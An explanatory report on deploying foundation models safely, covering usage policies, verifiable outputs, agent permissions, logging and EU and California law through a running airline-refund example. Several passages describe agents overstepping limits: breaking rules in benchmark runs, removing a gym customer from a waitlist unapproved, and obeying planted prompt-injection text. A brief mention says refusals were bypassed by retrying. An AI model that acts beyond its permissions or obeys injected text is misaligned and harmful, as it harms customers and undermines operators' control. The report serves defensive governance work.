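# Safe Deployment of Foundation Models: Usage Policies and Verifiable Outputs

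## How a foundation model reaches its users, and what can be checked

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many different tasks. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published by Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups), describes such models as starting points. Other organisations adapt them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or by writing instructions. The same model can translate a leaflet, draft a contract or write malware. Because developers cannot foresee every use, they publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and both developers and customers build checks on the models' outputs. How well the rules and checks work depends largely on who runs the model, who can see its inputs and outputs, and who controls the systems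 attached to it.

### Agents, tool calls and an airline

An agent is a model that acts over several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Definitions vary, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model outputs either text for the user or a tool call at each step. The tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the next step depends on it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds a validation step between the proposed action and its execution. It also separates read-only queries, which carry little risk, from writes and payments, which may be irreversible.

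A tool call is a structured request that a program carry out an action with given arguments. The model itself carries out nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* (documentation from the company that develops the Claude models) explains, the model emits the request, the customer's code runs the operation and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. The request has an identifier, a tool name and an input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. A refund might look like this:

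`{"id": "call_07", "name": "refund", "input": {"booking": "K7Q2M", "amount_usd": 180}}`

A program has to act on that line before any money moves. For a few tools, such as web search, the program runs on Anthropic's servers, and the customer usually learns what ran only afterwards. Any request that touches the customer's own systems goes through the customer's code before it is carried out.

An airline might build a support agent on a hosted model and give it tools to look up a booking, cancel it, and pay a refund. The airline doesn't allow the agent to cancel a booking once the passenger has flown any leg of it, and a person must approve any refund above $50. The flown-leg rule comes from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. Hong and colleagues give the $50 rule as a typical business constraint.

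Hong and colleagues found that writing these rules into the model's instructions, the obvious way to apply them, leaves gaps. In τ²-Bench, agents broke security and safety requirements in 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5, and an agent could cancel a flight that had already flown. Both models are well behind today's, and the rate has presumably fallen further. But an airline with money at stake wants to know whether a forbidden cancellation can happen at all, and a lower average rate doesn't establish that.

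### From provider to passenger

Several organisations may stand between the people who trained a model and the person using it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists four roles: the provider that trains the model, the adapter that fine-tunes it, the hosting service that makes it available, and the application developer, here called the deployer, that builds it into a product. One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

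| Party | What it normally sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data and test results; customers' prompts only under some hosting arrangements | A model's release; a customer's access to a hosted model |
| Cloud host | Traffic into and out of the model, by customer account | A request, a response, a customer's account |
| Adapter | Its own training examples and tests of the adapted model | Release of the adapted version |
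| Deployer | Its users' accounts, whole conversations, tool calls, its own databases | Any message or tool call; a user's account |
| User | Their own messages and the replies | Their own use; an action that needs their confirmation |

The division between provider and host varies by cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS runs a copy of the provider's software in accounts the provider cannot access, so the provider cannot see logs or prompts. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some customers, and that AWS staff may review whatever its classifiers flag. They do this because the provider made human review a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

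On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic itself runs the Claude models, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* adds that the company's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. For models that Microsoft sells directly, Microsoft does the filtering and the abuse analysis. If an airline used Claude on both clouds, two different companies would therefore read its flagged traffic. The same provider's rules would apply on both, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the company's policies for its most capable models on every platform that offers them.

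One party can also store the logs while another monitors them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a scheme in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated monitoring runs over them, and the customer's staff review the flags.

No party sees the whole system, however they divide the work. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with a customer-service chatbot much like the airline's and a workplace support bot. In the second example, an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a separate classifier labels the case a crisis, a model writes a crisis response, and the exchange ends in a formal report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning. The airline's host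 also has only a partial view. It can read a refund call and the booking details in the prompt, but it cannot check them against the airline's database. The airline can make that check, but it cannot inspect the model that produced the call. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that placing every legal obligation on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control.

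### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to models, from fully closed to fully open. The most important difference between these levels for enforcement is whether outsiders can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs.

When a model stays on servers that the provider or its host controls, that company can log or block any request, close the account behind it, or withdraw the model. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS reported on June 12, 2026, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock. Anthropic's November list again shows Fable 5 as generally available. A deployer that builds on a hosted model gets the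 protection of these controls but also risks such an interruption.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists among the benefits of downloadable weights that no provider can change or retire them. But monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that release gives up that control permanently. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, though anyone with the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers did not need to do so when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their cyber tasks, because they got past the refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but it does not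 remove copies that people have already saved. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

This matters more because downloadable models are capable. AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Some controls remain after a model is openly released. Partnership on AI points out that a company that hosts an open model and runs it for customers can monitor use much as a provider would. If the airline ran such a model on its own machines, it could still enforce both of its rules as before, because the cancel and refund tools are its own code. But no provider or host could see what the airline was doing with the model or cut off its access.

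### What a usage policy is, and what it is not

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a provider's binding statement of what people may and may not do with its models. People often confuse it with three other practices, which Partnership on AI treats as separate in its guidance.

A usage policy is distinct from the model's trained behaviour, meaning what the model tends to output and which requests it tends to refuse. A fraudster who gets a model to write a phishing letter has broken the policy even though the model complied. A model may also refuse a harmless request that no policy forbids. Training can make breaches rarer, but it is the policy that entitles a provider to close an account over one.

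A model card reports how a developer built and tested a model, what the model is for and where it falls short. An airline might read one before choosing a model and find that the model handles some languages badly. The card does not set out the airline's obligations as a customer.

A company's internal safety framework sets rules for the company itself, covering how it will assess dangerous capabilities, when it should hold a model back, and who oversees that decision. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding that the number of companies publishing these frameworks more than doubled during 2025. A framework may determine whether the airline ever gets access to a model, but it does not specify which uses of that model are off limits to the airline.

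The airline's two rules are the deployer's own, so they are not a usage policy either. A provider has no reason to care whether refunds need approval starting at $50 or at $500. Deployers' rules and usage policies are easy to confuse in practice because the same software can apply both.

### Three questions about an output

A verifiable output comes with evidence that someone other than its producer can check. Suppose the agent tells a passenger that it has cancelled the booking and that a $180 refund is on its way. An auditor would need separate evidence to check which system produced the message, whether the message is correct, and whether anyone authorised the action.

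For the system's identity, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, offer a precise test, which they call service integrity. Let *M\** be the model the customer contracted for and *S* the system that actually answers. Then for every request *x* in the customer's workload,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures the distance between the two systems' distributions of possible outputs and *ε* is a small tolerance. The bill must also match the published price. The airline cannot normally confirm any of this, since the interface through which it receives answers is also its only view of what ran. Resellers and gateways add another link, because one of them can advertise a well-known model and serve a cheaper one. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences, some of them aimed at dishonest providers, and found that customers could adopt none of the cryptographic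 or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation.

Checking whether the message is correct requires the airline's records, which show whether the booking system registered a cancellation and whether the fare rules yield $180. Proof that a particular model wrote the message does not help, since that model can state a wrong amount.

Authorisation depends on who asked, what the airline's rules allowed, how the airline worded them and who approved. Hong and colleagues call a requirement verifiable if one can prove from the agent's actions that the agent met it. The flown-leg rule is verifiable in this sense, but an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" is not if the word is left undefined, however much is logged.

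The answers can differ. Even if the contracted model calculates the right refund, the payment may still be a breach because nobody at the airline approved it.

### One request from start to finish

A signed-in passenger asks the agent to cancel a $180 booking and refund the fare. She has not flown any of it.

1. The message reaches the airline's software. The airline knows who the passenger is, and can reject the message or limit how many she sends.

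2. The software assembles the model's input from the airline's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools, and the passenger's words. The airline controls which tools it offers. It has less control over how the model weighs the text, because instructions and user messages reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and Zhou and colleagues observe that current models have no point at which to enforce a boundary between them.

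3. The host receives the request under the airline's account. It can check the account's standing, apply usage limits and run classifiers over the input.

4. The model generates a call to the look-up tool. Its training may produce a refusal at this point, and the host can filter the output before passing it on.

5. The airline's code receives the call. It can confirm that the booking belongs to this passenger before it fetches the record. The record then goes back through the host to the model, so any text that an outsider managed to plant in it now sits in the model's input too.

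6. The model generates a cancel call. The airline's code can compare the booking with the flight records and block the call if the passenger has flown any leg. She has not, so the call may proceed.

7. The model generates a refund call for $180. This exceeds $50, so the code can hold it until a member of staff approves. The order of steps matters here: if the cancellation has already gone through, the passenger has no seat and, for now, no money. A careful airline would ask for approval before carrying out either action.

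8. The passenger receives a reply. The airline can check its wording against what the tools actually did, and can store an action record: a log entry of what the agent did, on whose authority, under which policy and with what result.

9. Later, the host or the provider may find a pattern of misuse in whatever traffic it has kept. It can then question or suspend the account it knows, which is the airline's. AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users put in, so one abusive passenger can become a problem for the whole support desk unless the airline finds and blocks that passenger first.

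## What deployment guidance recommends, and which parts are law

Most published advice on deploying models is not binding, unlike the contract that lets a host suspend the airline's account over an abusive passenger. Non-profits and government agencies have written a good deal of this advice since 2023, and a company that ignores it usually faces no direct consequence. A smaller body of law, mainly in the European Union and California, now covers some of the same topics, but it binds the companies that train models much more than it binds an airline.

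### How Partnership on AI's advice varies

Partnership on AI released the first version of its guidance for public comment in 2023. It addressed only model providers. Commenters wanted more on other companies, so the 2024 version added advice for those that adapt models, host them or build applications with them, with particular attention to openly released models.

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* bases its advice on what a model can do and how the provider releases it. On the guidance's website, the provider first places its model in one of three capability classes. The lowest, "specialized narrow purpose", includes music generators. The middle class includes chatbots, code generators and voice-impersonation models. The highest, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", is for models that go well beyond the current state of the art. If a model doesn't fit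 neatly, the provider should choose the higher class. It then picks a release type: open access, restricted access through a hosted service, closed development inside the company, or a research release. A major update, such as connecting a model to live databases, is a reason to repeat the process.

Each combination produces a checklist of baseline practices, which are a suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. For a specialised model with open weights, a licence that prohibits harmful uses is only a recommended practice. So is monitoring, which may amount to reading user feedback on GitHub. For a hosted frontier model, terms of use and monitoring are baseline practices. The lower risk of specialised models and the developer's loss of control after an open release each explain part of the difference.

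The capability classes are out of date. According to the website, one sign of a frontier model is that the provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual in 2023, but today even a cheap hosted model with tool calls meets the criterion. A provider that took it literally would apply the strictest checklist to nearly everything it hosts.

### The checklist for a hosted frontier model

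The airline's model fits the combination of frontier capability and restricted access. For that combination, Partnership on AI recommends the following to the provider. (Provenance means where an output came from and what happened to it afterwards.)

| Area | Suggested minimum | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions | Publish terms of use that prohibit harmful applications and explain enforcement; verify customers' identity or eligibility; limit request rates; filter content; re-test these controls against attempts to bypass them | Take extra steps to ensure that users read and understand the terms |
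| Monitoring | Look for misuse, unintended uses, unfairness and risks from combining the model with others; plan how to respond | Explain the monitoring publicly while protecting privacy; study real-world effects |
| Incident reporting | Give staff and outsiders a secure way to report; notify regulators and partners of critical incidents | Contribute anonymised data to shared incident tracking |
| Provenance | Offer visible or audible labels and embedded signals for synthetic media; assess how easily people can manipulate them | Develop ways to identify other synthetic content, including text |
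| Information for deployers | Document appropriate uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk and safe development practices | Write safety checklists with the developers who will use them |

The list is sensible, but it contains no deadlines or thresholds, so each provider decides which incidents are critical and how quickly to report them. Partnership on AI acknowledges that baseline practices for incident reporting "are still emerging". Regularly publishing data on policy violations is a recommended practice but not a baseline one. The baseline practice is to join efforts to agree on a reporting format. An airline choosing between two providers that both follow the baseline therefore couldn't count on either to publish how often it finds violations.

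The provenance advice is also of limited use to the airline. Its baseline covers media that people could mistake for real recordings or events. A chat message promising a refund would fall under the further steps, if the guidance covers it at all.

The advice on withdrawing models is more useful to a deployer. The provider should set criteria in advance for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it during repairs, or retiring it permanently. An airline that knows those criteria can judge whether it needs a temporary backup or a new supplier.

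### What governments recommend for agents

The provider's checklist has little on which actions an agent may take inside a customer's systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers this. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and published it in May. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

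The agencies also recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, which would make little sense if agents could never take one. So although the airline shouldn't let an agent handle refunds on a strict reading, a reasonable compromise would let the agent look up bookings alone and require approval for consequential payments.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the resulting guidelines will be voluntary. The initiative's pages contain no instructions for deployers on permissions or logs. A related concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,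 2026), and later NIST blog posts cover those subjects.

#### Permissions

Both groups start from least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. The six agencies add that a system should check authorisation at every request. One of their invented scenarios, which is close to the airline's situation, shows why. A company's agent sorts support tickets and fetches account details. The company adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing the component's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the stored permission to reach account-management functions, and then moves to nearby agents that handle billing and refunds.

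For the airline, then, a successful sign-in should not be enough to authorize a refund ten steps later. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central "policy decision point", a service that rules on each request, along with credentials issued only when a sensitive action needs them. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely that harm is and whether it could be reversed.

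Reversibility can matter even in an ordinary gym-booking system. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The agency cited the case as an example of a risk it had described in May.

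In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo also argue for narrow permissions, because an agent given a broad goal may try several routes to it and use data or tools nobody expected. They are more wary of relying on human approval, because people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The airline's $50 limit could have this effect. If most fares cost more than $50, staff will approve refunds all day, and a recorded approval will be weak evidence that anyone read the request. A higher limit with fewer, more careful reviews might work better.

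#### Identity

The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a trusted registry, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Fisher and Galluzzo likewise want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. If an agent uses an employee's login instead, the logs show its actions as the employee's, and it is hard to establish who did what.

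Giving the airline's own agent an identity is fairly straightforward, but identifying passengers' agents is harder. If a passenger gives her airline password to a personal AI assistant, the airline might struggle to tell the two apart. NIST notes that work on credentials for consumers' agents is still at an early stage.

#### Logging

The six agencies want logs to show which tools an agent used and what those tools returned, in a form people can read. They recommend that agents have no write access to the logs and that a person review any request to delete one. They also acknowledge that agents produce so much repetitive text that an auditor can miss the few lines that matter.

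Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted procurement agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit trail looks legitimate because the actions came from a legitimate identity. Booth and colleagues therefore propose linking an agent's actions to the user who delegated the authority, and tracking where its prompts and data came from. For a refund, the log would need to connect the agent, the passenger and the employee who approved the payment.

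So far NIST has mostly asked industry questions about agent identity and authorisation. The project page from NIST's NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still soliciting comments. The centre plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples. The first phase would concentrate on agents used inside organisations, and later work might cover public-facing agents, such as those on an airline's support desk.

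#### Incidents during training and testing

"SI" in that project title stands for super intelligence, a term several US agencies now use for AI. The term also appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), in which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cyber agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers.

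Their technical advice includes routing an agent's network access through a monitored gateway, ideally limited to approved destinations. They also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or controls, and they give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a highly capable airline agent paid large refunds without approval or instruction, that could qualify. If it paid the same refunds because a passenger had planted text instructing it to, that would not count, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker directs.

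### Machine-readable policies and verifiable outputs

A machine-readable policy is written in a defined format that software can read and apply. The six agencies, Booth and colleagues, and Partnership on AI's frontier checklist do not recommend machine-readable policies or verifiable outputs in those words, though both would complement much of this advice.

The Australian Signals Directorate comes closest to describing a machine-readable policy. It recommends "declarative safety contracts" containing constraints that agents cannot override, which, together with a central decision point, would do much of what such a policy does. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to write a control policy and build "infrastructure for automated enforcement". Neither recommendation specifies a format, so an organisation could follow both with ordinary program code.

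Booth and colleagues raised verification first, in February, when they asked how agents could log actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". This was a question about logs rather than a recommendation about outputs. The six agencies went further in May, recommending that organisations check critical parts of an agent's output against several sources and that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. None of these bodies recommended machine-readable policies or verifiable outputs by name, so a vendor that cites them for either is paraphrasing.

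### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", its nearest term for foundation models. Article 53 requires a provider to prepare documentation and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, how it interacts with outside software, its licence, and information on its training data.

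An airline offering its agent in the EU is entitled to this material. The airline is probably both a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company that builds a model into a system, and a "deployer", its term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

The Act requires providers to disclose their use policy but does not specify what the policy must prohibit. It also bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whatever a provider's policy permits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also leaves the content of the policy to the provider, and its documentation form lets a provider state that it has no acceptable use policy. Signatories of the code agree to answer downstream companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. This could help an airline that wants to know how a model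 handles tool calls.

Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that don't sign must demonstrate it by other adequate means.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents.

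These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, although a downstream company such as the airline may lodge a complaint. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Until then, an airline still using an older model may have to work with less documentation.

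### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When these developers deploy a new model, they must publish a report that states its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. The airline can read that report, but SB 53 doesn't entitle it to the more detailed documentation that European customers can expect.

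Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation, including when they fail to follow their own framework. Companies previously wrote and revised these frameworks as they pleased. Making the frameworks legally enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

### Which recommendations bind whom

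A contract can make almost any recommendation binding between the companies that sign it. Statutes cover a narrower set.

| Recommendation | Who recommends it | How a contract can bind | Position under the AI Act and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit harmful uses | Partnership on AI | The provider makes its usage policy a condition of access | Providers must disclose applicable policies or restrictions; the contents are largely their choice |
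| Inform deployers | Partnership on AI | The customer negotiates for documentation | Binding on most providers in the EU; a public report in California |
| Report incidents | Partnership on AI; NIST, NSA and CISA | Either side agrees to notify the other | Binding for systemic-risk models in the EU and frontier developers in California |
| Limit agents' permissions and give them identities | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST | The airline demands both from its software supplier | No specific duty for an ordinary refund agent |
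| Log agents' actions | Australian Signals Directorate | The airline writes log contents and retention into the supply agreement | The EU's logging duties are for high-risk systems, which do not normally include a refund desk |

The recommendations in the last two rows would do the most to prevent a wrongful refund. Neither law specifies how the airline's agent should handle payments, so for these the airline relies on its own diligence and the contracts it signs. The EU's separate rules on marking synthetic content are meant to help people recognise AI output, and they don't help establish whether someone authorised a refund.

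### Whether advice without penalties changes anything

Critics of voluntary guidance point out that a company can endorse it, follow the easy parts and neglect the rest without penalty. There is some evidence to support them. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters including testing, security and disclosure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero, so the scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

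Deployers don't follow guidance any better. Security specialists have long warned against sharing passwords, yet NIST reports that sharing one's own credentials with agents has "quickly become a common pattern". Fisher and Galluzzo give no figure, but they plausibly explain that sharing a credential is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

Companies' support for the EU's code of practice has been uneven, even though the code has a legal purpose. In 2025, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies remained subject to the EU's AI Act.

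Defenders of voluntary guidance argue that its main effect comes later, through standards, contracts and legislation. Partnership on AI says it wants its framework to inform regulation, including the EU's code, and NIST's guidelines are meant to feed into industry standards. An airline can also write the six agencies' logging advice into a supplier's contract, which would make it a breach for the supplier not to keep the logs.

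Incident reporting went from advice to legal duty within about two years. Partnership on AI's checklist has providers notify regulators of critical incidents "according to established criteria", but doesn't give the criteria. SB 53 sets them in California law. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large companies that don't comply face a penalty. The EU's code sets deadlines that depend on the harm, starting at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

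It's harder to show that the guidance caused the change. The G7 governments endorsed similar advice on reporting incidents in October 2023, and European legislators were already negotiating duties for foundation models that year. Voluntary guidance probably helped make the idea familiar and gave drafters something to work from, but the dates don't support a stronger claim.

The legal duty to report is also much narrower than the guidance. Partnership on AI recommends channels through which anyone can report safety incidents or concerns. California requires reports of events such as deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Four thousand unapproved airline refunds would almost certainly not qualify, and the airline wouldn't have to report them in any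 case. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closer to covering such a case, since they list unauthorised transactions as possible incidents and recommend telling the government, but they are voluntary.

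## What usage policies prohibit and whom they bind

EU law requires providers to disclose their usage policies, and California requires frontier developers to publish their restrictions on use, but both leave companies to decide what to prohibit. Companies revise those decisions often. Anthropic and OpenAI each brought a new policy into force in November 2026, eight days apart. The two policies overlap a great deal but differ on when a person has to review a model's decisions, which is probably the part that matters most to an airline.

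### What Anthropic prohibits for everyone

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts: prohibitions that apply to every customer, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for a few kinds of product, such as public chatbots. According to an analysis by ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on November 12, 2026.

The universal prohibitions come under 15 headings. Many cover conduct that is a crime almost everywhere, such as fraud, human trafficking and the sexual abuse of children. Others go well beyond the law by barring customers from generating erotica, using the model's outputs to train another AI model without permission, or subjecting Anthropic's models to sustained and needless cruelty. One heading bans breaking any applicable law, so the policy also covers illegal uses it doesn't list.

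Several rules depend on consent or permission, which is rarely clear from a single request. For example, a customer may probe a computer network for weaknesses only if the network's owner has agreed, but customers with and without that agreement could type exactly the same request.

The surveillance rules are among the strictest. Customers may not use the model to make or even suggest decisions about whom the police should investigate, charge or detain. They may not track people without consent, and Anthropic's examples range from facial recognition to battlefield management. They may still track people who have agreed to it, for example to screen a financial account for fraud. The rules also ban scoring people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, which could affect an airline that wants its agent to rate passengers by how likely they are to abuse refunds.

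### When a qualified person must review

The second part of the policy covers advice and decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. It lists 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Each entry names particular acts, so "Finance" covers recommending a specific investment or preparing someone's tax return, but not every payment. "Employment" even includes setting a worker's shifts.

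In these areas the customer must have a qualified person meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the affected individual clearly that AI was involved, but need not name the model.

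Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works. It also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. In four situations, including the payment of an insurance claim, the customer may skip the human review if the outcome wholly favours the individual. A partial approval doesn't qualify, so an insurer's agent could pay a claim in full by itself but would need a reviewer before paying 80% of it. This protects claimants well enough, but the insurer itself has to guard against its agent paying fraudulent claims in full.

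Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 presented the requirements as rules for consumer-facing uses. The current text has no such limit, so the requirements also apply to an employer that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants.

### Equipment that can hurt people

Anthropic applies a different set of controls when a model's output drives hardware without human approval. They cover equipment that can do any of the following:

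- move through space that people share, as vehicles and drones do
- apply enough force to injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shut-offs
- run industrial processes where a fault could cause injury

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, when that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Any limits on variables such as speed, force and temperature must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model's output.

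Suppose the airline connected the model to a robotic baggage cart. Writing "never exceed 5 km/h" in the model's instructions would not be enough, because a mistake or a planted instruction that compromised the model's judgment could also make it ignore the limit. The cart's own controller would have to cap the speed. Anthropic exempts household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

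The policy has no similar requirement for payments. An airline could state its $50 refund limit only in the prompt without breaching the policy, even though the reasoning behind the speed cap applies equally to payments.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Under the policy, users are responsible for ensuring that agents they "build or deploy" comply, including in what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The airline is therefore responsible for the agent at its refund desk. It must ensure compliance, which is more than taking reasonable care, and the clause has no exception for an agent that does something unexpected. If a passenger plants text that makes the agent break a rule, the passenger has breached the policy too, since it bans prompt injection without Anthropic's authorisation, but on a plain reading the airline is still responsible for its agent.

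Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page that predates the November text, lists examples of prohibited agent use, including fraudulent or unauthorised payment processing and using stored credentials to get into another person's account. These examples seem aimed at people who use agents to steal. They are a poor fit for an honest airline whose agent pays a refund that no employee approved, and Anthropic would have little reason to treat the refund as abuse.

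The clause divides responsibility only between Anthropic and its customers. It can't determine whom a passenger may sue when an agent wrongly cancels her seat, because that depends on the law and her contract with the airline.

### How OpenAI's policy differs

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, is shorter and leaves more to interpretation. Its central rule for agents and high-stakes decisions prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It covers any decision, transaction or other step that would "materially affect" someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similar interests. OpenAI lists 12 example areas, several of which, including critical infrastructure, national security and product safety components, are not among Anthropic's 11.

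| Subject | Anthropic, from November 12 | OpenAI, from November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Whoever builds or deploys an agent must ensure that its actions comply | No separate clause; the rule on high-stakes automation covers actions and transactions |
| High-stakes decisions | Qualified reviewer and disclosure in 11 defined areas | Human review in an open-ended list of areas |
| Surveillance | No tracking without consent; no decisions in policing or criminal justice | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; police and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
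| Weapons | No design, production or operation of weapons | No development, procurement or use of weapons |
| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some government customers | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |

OpenAI doesn't say what counts as human review or who is qualified to do it, except that a licensed professional must be involved when a tool gives tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence. It makes no exception for favourable decisions. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't require every public-facing chatbot to disclose that it is AI, although it bans deceit and impersonation.

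Anthropic's general policy prohibits use for law-enforcement decisions altogether, while OpenAI prohibits use for law-enforcement, intelligence and national-security purposes unless it has reviewed and approved them. Approved customers must still preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), these principles already existed and the company has now added them to the policy.

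Anthropic's version gives a company's lawyers more detail. OpenAI's is harder to evade by finding a gap in a list, but sensible lawyers could disagree about what "materially" covers.

### The refund desk under both policies

The $180 refund from earlier falls outside all 11 of Anthropic's areas, and if the fare rules fix the amount, the exemption for fixed rules would cover it anyway. OpenAI's rule mentions transactions and financial activities, but an ordinary refund of that size probably doesn't materially affect the passenger's interests. Neither provider would require a person to approve the refund, so the airline's own $50 rule is stricter than either policy.

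However, the airline's threshold applies only when the agent approves a payment. Both policies are mainly concerned with harm to the individual, which is more likely when the agent refuses. If the agent refused a family's request for $4,000, the threshold would not apply, even though an OpenAI customer should consider sending that decision to a member of staff.

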